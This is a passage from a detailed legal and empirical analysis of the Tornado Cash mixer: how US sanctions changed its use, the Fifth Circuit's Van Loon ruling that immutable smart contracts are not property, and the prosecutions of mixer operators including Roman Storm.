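They base this partly on where depositors got their money. The share of depositors who had received funds directly from an exchange that checks its customers' identities fell from about 14 per cent before the sanctions to under 3 per cent afterwards. The share whose money came from addresses with no known owner rose from 76 to 95 per cent, and more people deposited within a day of creating their wallets, which Wu and Bear consider typical of users who want to avoid identification.

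This evidence is weaker than it looks, because exchanges had started blocking customers who dealt with Tornado Cash, which gave lawful users good reason to move money through a new wallet first. A user who did so would drop out of the 14 per cent and join the 95 per cent. The change probably reflects both lawful users leaving and the remaining ones using new wallets, but the data can't separate the two effects.

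Liu and colleagues examined a public list of 80 attacks on Ethereum services during the sanctions, each with losses above $100,000. In nine cases the victims got their money back, and in 11 the thief kept it in a form that nobody could freeze. In the other 60 the thief laundered the money, and Tornado Cash was the main method in 47 of them (78 per cent). Many thieves had also used Tornado Cash beforehand, to pay for their attacks with money that nobody could trace to them.

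On each of the three busiest days for deposits during the sanctions, most of the deposits came from a single thief. On 8 August 2024, exactly two years after the designation, a thief who had robbed the Nomad bridge deposited 14,509 ETH, 99.5 per cent of that day's total. The Treasury had mentioned the Nomad theft when it announced the sanctions.

This proves that sanctions didn't cut criminals off from the mixer, but they may still have had some effect. Liu and colleagues don't give the share of thieves who used Tornado Cash before August 2022, and if it was 95 per cent, the sanctions discouraged some. Counting attacks also gives a theft of $100,000 the same weight as one of $100 million. Wu and Bear report that by 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had largely moved to other methods, such as bridges and decentralised exchanges, where people trade through smart contracts instead of a company.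 Both findings can be right if the biggest thieves left Tornado Cash and smaller ones kept using it.

Criminal use of the mixer probably fell under the sanctions, though by a smaller proportion than lawful use. People deposited 3.49 million ETH before the sanctions and 1.01 million during an almost equal period under them. If the St. Louis estimate is right and 30 per cent of the earlier volume was illicit, criminals had deposited roughly 1.05 million ETH. To match that amount under the sanctions, they would have had to make practically every deposit. That seems unlikely, since the pools for small deposits recovered best and thieves with millions to hide have little use for them. The estimate is uncertain, and the amount available to launder also changes from year to year with the size of the thefts.

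The mixer also worked less well for criminals who kept using it, because a thief who supplies nearly all of a day's deposits stands out. That thief must leave the money in for longer or accept a greater risk that someone will match the withdrawals to the deposits. Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* quotes a similar judgement from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, that sanctions on decentralised services discourage people from using them but don't stop all use.

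The sanctions thus worked as a deterrent, and deterrence works best on people with something to lose. An employee who wants to keep a salary private can easily give up a mixer, but a hacker who has already stolen $20 million is unlikely to worry about also violating sanctions.

### Mixers that screen their users

Some people who gave up Tornado Cash still wanted privacy, and Railgun, a different kind of mixer, became popular. Wu and Bear found that Railgun's share of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network rose from 13 per cent in 2022 to about 70 per cent in 2025, when Tornado Cash had 25 per cent.

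Since May 2023 Railgun has checked deposits against lists of addresses linked to hacks, scams and sanctions, and rejected money from any listed address. Users whose money passes can later prove this to an exchange without revealing anything else about their transactions. Privacy Pools, which opened in March 2025, accepts every deposit but checks withdrawals. Users must prove that their money came from a set of deposits approved by an outside screening company, without showing which deposit was theirs. Privacy Pools handled 5 per cent of transactions in 2025.

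Both systems separate lawful users from thieves far more precisely than a ban on the whole mixer can. But they bring back an intermediary, the company that keeps the list, which can make mistakes, exclude people for bad reasons or come under pressure from an enforcer. The lists are also limited by the information behind them, so a thief who deposits before anyone has reported the theft may get through.

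People arriving from Tornado Cash seem to have known about the checks. Liu and colleagues found that 75 per cent of those who made several deposits with Railgun sent a small test amount first, compared with 39 per cent at the exchange Binance. At services without such checks, people usually sent a large sum straight away.

The sanctions may have helped Railgun grow by making a clean record valuable, but its growth didn't make up for Tornado Cash's decline. Average daily transactions across all Ethereum mixers were 48 per cent lower during the sanctions than before. That figure excludes cheaper networks such as Arbitrum and Polygon, which hosted nearly half of all mixer activity by 2025, so studies of Ethereum's main network alone overstate how many people stopped using mixers.

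### After the sanctions

The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, after the appeals court ruled against it. If the sanctions had kept people away, some should have returned afterwards, and they did. Bitquery counted 69 per cent more deposits in April than in March, and more than twice as many depositing wallets.

The timing suggests that users cared more about the sanctions list itself than about the law behind it. The appeals court ruled in November 2024, but users made only 4,398 deposits in the first quarter of 2025, roughly as many as in a typical quarter of 2024. Deposits rose to 9,520 in the second quarter.

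Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data end on 19 June 2025, describe the rebound as limited in one passage and absent in another. Their deposit data were complete. They counted 201,751 deposits on Ethereum since the mixer's launch, and Bitquery counted 203,137 by the end of that month. But deposits had recovered to only about two fifths of their spring 2022 level, and a recovery of that size is easy to overlook on a chart that includes the earlier peak. The conclusion that confidence would not return was premature, because in July 2026 the mixer received 11,419 deposits, more than in any earlier month.

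The record is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly two thirds of the July deposits were for 0.1 ETH, the smallest amount the mixer accepts, and together these made up only 0.6 per cent of the money. Traffic on Ethereum had also roughly doubled since 2022. Deposits per million Ethereum transactions in the mixer's best quarter since the sanctions were only two thirds of the earlier peak. About a third fewer wallets were making deposits, though wallets are only a rough guide to the number of people.

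A few large users account for much of the money. The hundred biggest depositors supplied 24 per cent of the ether before the sanctions and 42 per cent after. On 5 November 2025, 16 new wallets supplied most of the 106,940 ETH deposited that day, a third of the total for the quarter. Each had received its money from a single other wallet, and three deposited exactly 5,200 ETH, so one person or group probably controlled them all. On 23 July 2026, about $57 million went in, $44 million of it from whoever had robbed the trading service Drift, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026). Large thefts can therefore raise a month's total whether or not ordinary users have come back.

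Some legal risk remained after the delisting in March 2025. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes that the Treasury kept Semenov on the sanctions list. Prosecutors also continued their case against another founder, whom a jury convicted on one charge that August. Deposits kept rising through the autumn, so the conviction doesn't seem to have deterred many users, though it may have deterred some.

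The number of Tornado Cash relayers fell from 3,114 before the sanctions to 1,619 after them and hasn't recovered. The 20 largest now handle 81 per cent of relayed withdrawals, up from 60 per cent. An enforcer who wanted to put pressure on the mixer again would have fewer people to find.

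## Van Loon v. Treasury: whether code that nobody controls is property

The sanctions on Tornado Cash ended after six of its users sued the Treasury and won on appeal. They argued that the law behind the sanctions let the government block only property, and that a program nobody can own isn't property. They didn't dispute that North Korean hackers had laundered money through the mixer. Joseph Van Loon, the first-named plaintiff, had used it because he wanted to run a blockchain service without attracting hackers. Tyler Almeida had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift.

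### What the Treasury had to show

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat can block "any property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". A later law gives the president a similar power over the property of people who help North Korea's government. The Treasury uses both powers on the president's behalf. To sanction the mixer's contracts, it had to show that Tornado Cash was a foreign person or entity, that the contracts were property, and that Tornado Cash had an interest in them.

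The Treasury's regulations define all these terms broadly. An entity can be an association or any "other organization", and an interest can be indirect. The definition of property lists dozens of things, from bank deposits and ships to patents, and includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever".

The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash was an organisation made up of its founders, its other developers and its DAO, and that the organisation's interest lay in fees. When a user withdrew money through a relayer, a contract called the relayer registry usually took a fee from the relayer and passed it to people who had locked up their TORN tokens to vote. By the government's count, about 84 per cent of the mixer's transactions used relayers, so these token holders earned more as use of the pools grew.

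### How the developers gave up control

When the developers published the pools in 2019, they could still change the code. CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020) reports that they finished a "trusted setup ceremony" on 10 May 2020, with 1,114 contributions. Each contributor added random data to the values that the mixer uses to check zero-knowledge proofs. After that, someone could forge a proof and steal other users' deposits only if all the contributors had colluded. On 18 May the developers updated the contracts and destroyed the keys that let them change the code.

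The appeals judges later treated these two events as one and said that more than a thousand volunteers had removed the developers' control. Only the developers could give up their keys, and they did so a week after the ceremony. The mistake doesn't affect the outcome, because nobody could change the pools once the developers had given up their keys.

Other parts of Tornado Cash could still be changed. The Treasury's first designation covered 37 contracts. At least 20 of them, including the pools, were immutable, but the relayer registry and the governance contract where holders locked their tokens were not. The DAO could vote on new projects and some optional features but had no power over the pools. Most token holders had never registered to vote.

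### The district court sides with the Treasury

Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in Austin, ruled for the Treasury on 17 August 2023. In his *Order* (2023), he followed earlier decisions requiring courts to accept an agency's application of its own rules on national security unless that application was "plainly inconsistent" with them.

The Treasury won on every point under that standard. Pitman defined an association as a body of people who have combined for a common purpose, and he counted Tornado Cash as one, citing its job advertisements and its fund for paying key contributors. He compared token holders who never voted to shareholders who skip meetings. The smart contracts, he held, were unilateral contracts, in which one side makes an offer that anyone can accept by doing something, as with a reward for finding a lost dog. The users had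 compared the pools to a vending machine because both work unattended, but Pitman replied that a vending machine is itself an example of a unilateral contract.

The users also compared the DAO to a power company, which earns more in hot weather but has no property interest in the weather. Pitman answered that the company does own the equipment that produces and transmits the power. Neither comparison fits well, because the developers built the pools, unlike the weather, and nobody could switch the pools off, as a power company can with its equipment.

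### The Fifth Circuit's reasoning

On 26 November 2024 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that ruling. The panel's opinion, *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), starts from the word "property", which the 1977 Act doesn't define. Courts give an undefined word its ordinary meaning at the time Congress passed the law, and dictionaries of the period describe property as something a person can own. Ownership requires some control, though not complete control. The Supreme Court has called the right to exclude others one of the most essential parts of ownership.

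Nobody has that right over the pools, because nobody can change them, remove them or stop anyone from using them. Even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force. The panel concluded that nobody can own the pools, so they aren't property and the Treasury had no power to block them.

The Treasury also relied on its regulations, which contain a long list of what counts as property. The panel held that everything on the list, including what its general phrases cover, is something a person can own. It then held that the code fit neither of the two most promising items.

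A contract needs at least two parties. The operator of a custodial mixer can offer to mix deposits, and a customer can accept. Someone who uses an immutable pool has no other party to contract with. Willett added that if publishing the code had ever been an offer, the developers revoked it when they gave up control. He also argued that the vending machine comparison worked against the Treasury, because a vending machine's owner can restock, unplug or destroy it, and Tornado Cash could do none of these things to the pools.

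The panel held that the pools are not services, because they involve no human effort. They are tools that do nothing until somebody makes a deposit or withdrawal.

In its remaining argument, about the fees, the Treasury compared the pools to patents, which bring in money without being physical objects. Willett replied that a patent has an owner and that the pools pay nobody. The fees came from the changeable registry and went to individual token holders, and the Treasury had offered no evidence that any of them were foreign.

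### How much depended on Loper Bright

Between the two rulings, in June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. In the new case, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to find the best reading themselves. The Fifth Circuit therefore faulted Pitman for deferring to the Treasury.

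The Treasury would have had a much better chance under the test used before *Loper Bright*, although the panel said it would have lost even under its own definitions. Pitman had applied those definitions, which include the broad phrase "contracts of any nature whatsoever," and ruled for the Treasury because he asked only whether its reading was plainly wrong.

*Loper Bright* also allows courts to defer to an agency when Congress has expressly let it define a term. The 1977 Act authorises regulations "prescribing definitions", so the Treasury could argue that this exception covers its definitions. The panel mentioned the exception without deciding whether it applied.

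### Is the argument sound?

The panel asked whether anyone *could* own the pools, so the central argument holds even though plenty of property has no owner. A ship drifting without a crew is still property because somebody can board it, take control and keep others off, whereas nobody can do that with the pools.

The argument about services is weaker. If a company offered the same mixing on an unattended server, few people would deny that it was providing a service, however little work its staff did. The pools differ in having no company behind them, so this argument mostly repeats the one about ownership. The point about the withdrawn offer is also odd, because people who revoke an offer normally stop honouring it, and the pools kept paying out as before.

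Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of separate rights. Inverse Condemnation (2024), a blog on property law, accepted the court's conclusion but doubted that code that nobody controls fits that description at all.

The panel ruled on the code, not on the ether held in it. That ether still belongs, in any ordinary sense, to whoever holds the secret note for withdrawing it. The Treasury had sanctioned the Lazarus Group separately, so Americans still could not lawfully deal in that group's share. That ban is hard to apply because mixers are designed to hide whose share is whose.

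### What the Treasury can still sanction

The ruling leaves open whether the Treasury can sanction the DAO, the relayers or the changeable contracts. The panel expressly declined to decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in the pools. Levin, McDonald and colleagues point out in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that changeable contracts may remain within the Treasury's reach because people control them. The law firm BCLP similarly notes in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that many DAOs keep some control over the services they run, and the court's reasoning would not seem to protect those DAOs.

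Sanctioning the Tornado Cash DAO would still be difficult, because a court would have to accept that it is an entity. A federal court in California had already accepted that Ooki DAO was an association, but Edith Jones, one of the three appeals judges, sounded sceptical at the hearing. According to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group that supported the users, she called the sanctions "a solution in search of an entity" and asked whether everyone in the courtroom with a Rolex formed a Rolex entity.

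People who vote together and share fees may form an organisation, even if it doesn't control everything it built. The group argues that Tornado Cash can't be an entity because the mixer would keep working if the developers and the DAO disappeared, but that shows only that nobody runs the pools. The Treasury would have more trouble proving a foreign interest, since it had no evidence that foreign token holders collected fees.

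Relayers are easier targets because each has an operator who takes payment. A foreign relayer who handled money for North Korea would be a fairly ordinary candidate for sanctions. Users rely on relayers to keep their withdrawals private, so the Treasury could do real damage to the mixer with the powers it still has. But some relayers kept operating after 2022, which suggests that some would ignore sanctions.

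### Delisting, remand and the Coin Center case

The appeals court sent the case back to Pitman with instructions to rule for the users. The Treasury chose not to appeal, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) notes. On 18 March 2025 the Treasury asked Pitman to limit his judgment to the immutable contracts or to pause the case so it could delist Tornado Cash. It also warned that cancelling the whole designation would harm national security.

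Three days later, Treasury removed the entire designation, including the website and the changeable contracts. In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), it said it had exercised its "discretion" after considering "novel legal and policy issues", and did not say that the court had required the removal. The same day, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025), government lawyers told Pitman that the dispute was "now moot".

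If Pitman had agreed, the case could have ended without a judgment against the Treasury. The users objected, and on 28 April he ruled for them, as MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reports. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* quotes his explanation that the Treasury had not promised to leave Tornado Cash alone and might reenact "precisely the same" designation. He set the designation aside and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

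His order thus also covered the changeable contracts, although the appeals court had not ruled on them. The order doesn't clearly prevent a new and narrower designation. That April, the DeFi Education Fund concluded that the Treasury still claimed wide powers over changeable protocols and their developers, according to CryptoSlate's *OFAC keeps developers in the crosshairs despite Tornado Cash delisting*.

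Coin Center, a group that campaigns for the freedom to use cryptocurrency, had brought a parallel case in Florida and lost in 2023. It appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where a ruling for the Treasury would have conflicted with Van Loon. The Supreme Court often steps in when appeals courts disagree. The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to an end* (2025) reports that both sides asked the court to end the case because the sanctions had been lifted. CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* reports that the Eleventh Circuit vacated the Florida ruling on 3 July 2025, which left it with no force as precedent. Van Loon binds federal courts in only three states, so judges elsewhere can disagree with it.

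### Could Congress close the gap?

Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law, but said that only Congress could change the law. The panel had interpreted a statute rather than the Constitution, so a short amendment could reverse the result.

The Treasury had been asking for wider powers before it lost the case. Its *Counter TF Legislative Proposals* (2023) named mixers among the tools that terrorist groups use to hide money. In April 2024 Wally Adeyemo, the deputy secretary, urged senators to extend existing powers explicitly to digital assets, according to ICBA's *Treasury repeats call for new authorities to target crypto crime* (2024).

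Senators have tried at least twice to expand sanctions powers over crypto. Coin Center's *Senate Attaches Controversial Crypto Sanctions Bill to Must-Pass Intelligence Legislation* objects that one bill could make Americans liable for network fees that happened to reach a sanctioned person, even though users can't choose who processes their transactions. After the Van Loon ruling, Senator Jack Reed proposed a more direct remedy. His amendment to the GENIUS Act, a stablecoin bill, would let the president use sanctions powers against "blockchain-enabled smart contracts". Neither proposal seems to have become law.

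Coin Center's *An amendment to the GENIUS act would give the President unchecked power* argues that Reed's wording would allow bans on contracts with no connection to any foreign person. The objection is serious because the 1977 Act's foreign-interest requirement is one of its main limits. A narrower law could require the Treasury to show that sanctioned groups supplied much of a contract's money, and guarantee everyone else time to withdraw.

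Such a law might also face a free speech challenge. Pitman rejected one against the sanctions in 2023, reasoning that the right to donate to a cause doesn't include a right to use a particular service, and that programmers could still study and teach the code. The users didn't appeal that ruling, so the Fifth Circuit never considered it. Like the sanctions, a new law could only deter people from using the pools.

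### A reward for throwing away the keys

The ruling gives developers a reason to make their contracts immutable, because under it the Treasury can't sanction a contract that nobody can change, but may be able to sanction one that they can. Yet developers would need to be able to change a contract to fix a bug, block a thief or obey a court order. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes a direct conflict between the ruling and legislation that requires a DAO's contracts to be upgradeable. Developers who comply with that legislation may expose their contracts to sanctions.

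Tornado Cash's developers destroyed their keys more than four years before the ruling, so they can't have been responding to it. It is unknown how many other developers have destroyed theirs because of the ruling. Two drawbacks reduce the advantage of doing so. Developers who destroy every key can't fix mistakes in the code. They also find it harder to earn money from the project, because an arrangement like the relayer registry can still be sanctioned if they are able to change it.

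The ruling protects the code but not the people who wrote it. Roman Semenov stayed on the sanctions list, though only under the North Korea programme. The criminal charges against him and his co-founder Roman Storm did not depend on whether the pools were property.

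## Prosecuting the people who built and ran mixers

By the time of the Van Loon ruling, prosecutors had charged the people who wrote Tornado Cash's contracts. They had already spent years prosecuting the operators of custodial mixers, who hold their customers' money. Those mixers were easier targets because arresting the operators or seizing their servers generally shut the service down. The Tornado Cash prosecutions have produced two convictions, but the contracts are still running.

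### Mixers that hold the money

Bitcoin Fog opened in October 2011 and charged customers a fee to mix their bitcoin. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia says in *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison* that it handled more than 1.2 million bitcoin, worth nearly $400 million at the time of the transactions. L33tz and Baydakova give another government figure, $336 million. The mixer ran for almost ten years and stopped only when agents arrested its operator, Roman Sterlingov, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021.

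A custodial mixer can't run for long without its operator, who controls the server that determines who gets paid and the private keys that sign the payments. A court can also confiscate the pooled funds. Sterlingov had to forfeit about 1,345 bitcoin in the mixer's wallet, worth more than $103 million when the judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison.

Investigators identified Sterlingov partly through his accounts at several cryptocurrency exchanges. The accounts were in his own name, and most of the cryptocurrency in them traced back to Bitcoin Fog.

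The prosecutors say most of the mixer's bitcoin came from darknet markets, hidden websites that sell drugs and other illegal goods. The direct deposits they counted from those markets make up about 41 per cent of the bitcoin but only 14 per cent of the dollar value, because the markets mostly used the mixer when bitcoin was cheap. Bitcoin that came from the markets indirectly may bring their share above half.

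The law on custodial mixers is fairly clear. In 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in the case of Helix, another custodial mixer, that receiving bitcoin and sending it on to hide its source "qualifies as money transmission". A business that transmits money in the United States generally needs a state licence and must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering.

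An operator who stays free can open another mixer. Blender closed around the time the Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, and a similar mixer called Sinbad opened that autumn. American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized Sinbad's website in November 2023. US prosecutors later charged three Russians with running both mixers, and police arrested two of them in December 2024.

Sinbad had been a favourite of North Korea's hackers. In March 2024 the blockchain analysis company Elliptic reported that they had gone back to Tornado Cash, probably because Sinbad was gone. The closure had apparently sent some of Sinbad's worst customers to a mixer that the authorities couldn't close.

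### Samourai Wallet: a central server but no custody

Samourai Wallet was a bitcoin app whose users kept their own private keys. Its mixing feature, Whirlpool, combined payments from several users into one transaction that paid out equal amounts, so an observer couldn't tell which payout belonged to whom. Each user had to sign for their own coins, and the company behind the app couldn't spend or freeze them. But the company ran the server that Whirlpool needed to bring users together, and it charged for the service.

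In April 2024 the authorities arrested the founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, and seized the company's servers and domain name. Mixing stopped, although users could still access their money with their own keys. Like Bitcoin Fog, Whirlpool depended on a machine that police could seize, but it held no pool of customers' money to confiscate.

The lack of custody also made the legal case less certain. The journalist L33tz reports in *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says* that the Samourai prosecutors had consulted FinCEN, whose senior staff told them that not holding the private keys "would strongly suggest" Samourai wasn't a money services business, the category that has to register. A later court filing suggested that the prosecutors had withheld this from the defence.

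Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run a money transmitting business that handled criminal proceeds. Rodriguez got five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill got four. Because of the pleas, no jury or appeals court decided whether a company counts as transmitting money that it has no power to move.

### The Dutch verdict on Alexey Pertsev

Tornado Cash's pools didn't even need a coordinating server. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of its three founders, in Amsterdam two days after the US Treasury sanctioned the mixer. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison.

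Pertsev argued that he had helped write a neutral privacy tool and couldn't stop other people from abusing it. The judges replied that the mixer worked as designed, hiding the origin of money automatically, and that its founders had built in almost nothing to keep criminals out. The founders knew from public reports that thieves were using it, and they carried on. The court said that if Pertsev had wanted the power to act against abuse, he should have included it in the design.

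The Dutch judges therefore held the contracts' immutability against Pertsev, while the Fifth Circuit later treated it as the reason the Treasury couldn't block them. The courts were answering different questions, since a person can be guilty of making something that nobody owns. But the Dutch reasoning is hard to limit to mixers. Anyone who publishes a strong encryption program knows that some criminals will use it and that nobody can recall it. The court could distinguish Tornado Cash by its purpose and the amount of stolen money in it, but both are differences of degree.

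Pertsev appealed. In February 2025 he got supervised release ahead of the appeal, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

### The three charges against Roman Storm

US prosecutors charged the other two founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. Semenov is still at large. Storm, who lives in Washington State, went on trial in New York in July 2025. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) lists three conspiracy charges, so prosecutors had to prove an agreement to commit the crime for each one.

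| Charge | What Storm must have agreed to do | Maximum sentence | Jury's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Carry out transactions with criminal proceeds, designed to hide their origin or ownership | 20 years | No verdict |
| Unlicensed money transmitting | Run a business that moved funds he knew came from crime or were meant to support it | 5 years | Guilty |
| Sanctions violations | Wilfully break US sanctions, in this case those on North Korea's Lazarus Group | 20 years | No verdict |

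The law firm Venable (2025) attributes the split to the different states of mind the charges require. To convict Storm of laundering or sanctions violations, the jury had to find that he intended the crime. For the transmitting charge, the jury only had to find that he knew what kind of money was passing through.

The jurors also asked whether the sanctions covered intermediary wallets, which are addresses that a thief can put between a sanctioned address and the mixer. Venable says the answer was essentially no, which can't have helped the prosecution on the sanctions charge. After the verdict, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to detain Storm before sentencing, DL News reports.

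### What the founders still ran

Since nobody could change the pools after May 2020, the prosecutors focused on how the founders ran the service around them. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, states that they paid for critical infrastructure, advertised the service and made more than $12 million from it. It also says that Storm knew of numerous thefts whose proceeds, over $1 billion in total, went through the mixer. He kept the service running while hundreds of millions of dollars stolen from the Ronin network passed through it, even after the FBI had publicly linked the stolen money to the Lazarus Group.

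(That press release doesn't mention that the jury failed to agree on the two more serious charges.)

The website was the clearest evidence of control. The founders' company, Peppersec, paid Infura to connect the site to Ethereum. Baydakova's *No Acquittal For Storm Today* describes an April 2026 hearing where Failla asked whether the website was the main way people reached Tornado Cash. Storm's lawyer, Brian Klein, replied that it wasn't essential and didn't transfer any funds.

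Both sides have a point. The pools kept working after the website went down in August 2022, but a business can depend on its website even if determined customers could manage without it.

The prosecutors also relied on the relayer registry, which the project introduced in March 2022, the month of the Ronin theft. Relayers had to lock up TORN tokens for the website to offer their services. Ben Arad, for the prosecution, argued that the registry improved users' anonymity and raised demand for TORN. Klein said it only made the mixer more decentralised, and that Storm hadn't earned money from Tornado Cash. The claim about Storm's earnings is hard to reconcile with the $12 million, unless Klein meant that the founders made their money by selling tokens rather than collecting fees.

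The defence mainly argued that Storm had published code and never held anyone's funds, since users kept control of their deposits throughout. The prosecutors answered that although a user's wallet might make the deposit, withdrawals "are performed exclusively by Tornado Cash". This is true only if "Tornado Cash" includes the pools, whose payments Storm couldn't stop. The case against him is weaker for the pools than for the website and the registry, which he and his colleagues could have shut down or changed.

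The two sides also disagreed about what Storm should have done. The developers had added a filter from the company Chainalysis to screen out sanctioned addresses, which the prosecution dismissed as "window dressing". An expert witness said that Storm could have set up a register of users. Arad told Failla that Storm could have made the service "less hospitable" to criminals, or at least walked away when he learned that they were using it. Walking away would have made laundering less convenient, but thieves who found another way in could still have used the pools.

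Arad went further and said that innocent users' money was "dirtied" too, because it helped to hide the stolen money. This correctly describes how a mixer works, but it is too broad a basis for guilt, because it would apply to every mixer that even one thief has used, and mixers are legal.

Failla asked whether the prosecutors were claiming that the founders had designed the improvements to help criminals, and doubted there was evidence for this. Storm's lawyers cited an old case about a merchant who sold sugar to an illegal distillery. The merchant knew what the sugar was for, but wasn't part of the conspiracy because he had no stake in the distillery. The prosecution can cite a 1943 Supreme Court decision that upheld the conviction of a drug company for selling a doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have needed. Most of Storm's customers weren't criminals, as in the sugar merchant's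 case, but he kept serving large illicit customers when he had good reason to know who they were, as the drug company did.

### A licensing crime without a licence

The law behind Storm's one conviction, Section 1960 of the federal criminal code, makes a money transmitting business illegal if it lacks a required state licence, has failed to register with FinCEN, or moves money that the defendant knows to be criminal. In May 2025 prosecutors dropped the claim that Tornado Cash should have registered with FinCEN, leaving only the third ground for trial.

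This left the prosecutors pursuing an unlicensed business without alleging that it needed a licence. Failla warned them before the trial that they were "walking a really fine line". Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center asked how anyone could be unlicensed if no agency licensed the conduct. Storm argues that the third ground applies only to businesses that have registered. The prosecutors reply that this reading would let a business move any amount of criminal money as long as it had failed to register.

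The prosecutors have the better argument on this point, because the three grounds are alternatives and "unlicensed" is little more than a label for all of them. It is harder to say whether someone can run a money *transmitting* business without ever controlling the money. FinCEN's 2019 guidance treats services that don't hold customers' funds as outside the agency's rules. But Failla ruled that Section 1960 doesn't require control, and she declined to read that requirement into it.

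She also barred Storm from mentioning FinCEN at the trial, because the registration charge was gone. The jury never heard what the agency's staff had told the Samourai prosecutors. The ruling may be correct as a matter of evidence, since FinCEN's view of its own registration rules doesn't settle what a criminal statute means. But that view bears on whether developers had fair warning that they were breaking the law. Failla has acknowledged how open the issue is. DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) quotes her remark that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play".

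### Is publishing code protected speech?

Storm argued from the start that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers writing and publishing code. American courts have often treated code as speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. His lawyers added that prosecutors thought he should have built a different service, and that a government that could require this could dictate what any programmer writes. They also accused prosecutors of attacking the mixer's message by telling jurors that "privacy" meant hiding money for criminals.

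Failla rejected the argument in September 2024, in an hour-long oral ruling that Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2024) summarises. She held that the "functional capability" of code isn't speech. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm to face trial*, she didn't consider Tornado Cash "meaningfully different" from other businesses that transmit money. Blockhead (2024) quotes her as saying that if the jury accepts that Storm is on trial merely for writing code, "then it will acquit".

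Coin Center, which had filed a brief supporting Storm, argued in *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev’s motion to dismiss* that the judge had skipped over the serious issues. The prosecutors rely on *Corley*, a 2001 appeals decision about a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges in that case treated code as speech but let the government regulate what the code does. Coin Center maintains that later decisions have overtaken *Corley*.

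Storm also proposed a less restrictive way to fight laundering, in which mixer users would keep their own records and show them to exchanges. Prosecutors answered that if such alternatives could defeat a prosecution, the government could never enforce the law against large money launderers.

The reply to the free-speech argument is convincing when applied to the website and the payments to Infura. A bank doesn't escape the law because its software is a form of expression. The reply is less convincing when applied to the prosecutors' complaint that the mixer had no user register. That part of the charge depends partly on which features Storm chose to write, so a developer who only published the same design might face the same complaint. The jury didn't have to decide about such a developer, because Storm had done much more than publish a design.

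### The acquittal motion and the retrial

Storm asked Failla on 30 September 2025 to acquit him on all three counts. She can do so only if no rational juror, viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, could have convicted him. His lawyers argue that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. Prosecutors replied in November, and the two sides argued the motion on 9 April 2026. It is still pending.

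Inner City Press (2026) reports that the prosecutors asked for a second trial in October 2026 on the charges that had divided the jury. The retrial is now set for 26 April 2027. The prosecutors also told Failla that a recent Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, didn't apply. That case concerned an internet provider whose customers had pirated music, and it raised a similar question about how far a company is responsible for what its customers do.

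Much of the April hearing was about whether the trial should have taken place in New York. None of the founders lived there, so the prosecutors had to show that somebody made the agreement in the district or did something there to advance it. They pointed to a New York investor in Peppersec, a hacker in the city who had used the mixer, a New York lawyer who wrote to the founders on behalf of an exchange that had been robbed, and Infura's Manhattan bank. Storm's lawyers replied that the investment was irrelevant, that the hacker had used the mixer before his theft and not to launder the proceeds, and that Peppersec had paid Infura in cryptocurrency or through a bank in Buffalo.

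These links look weak, and the same court has taken such objections seriously. In May 2025, it threw out a jury's verdict against Avraham Eisenberg, who had manipulated a cryptocurrency market, partly because prosecutors hadn't tied his conduct to New York (Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025)).

In the Bitcoin Fog case, Sterlingov had also argued that he was tried in the wrong place. In 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld his conviction, finding that the case was adequately connected to the city and that the forensic evidence was reliable enough (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). Prosecutors now cite that ruling against Storm, though it doesn't bind a court in New York. Even if Storm won solely on the location of his trial, they could probably try him again elsewhere, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that a trial in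 the wrong place doesn't prevent a second one.

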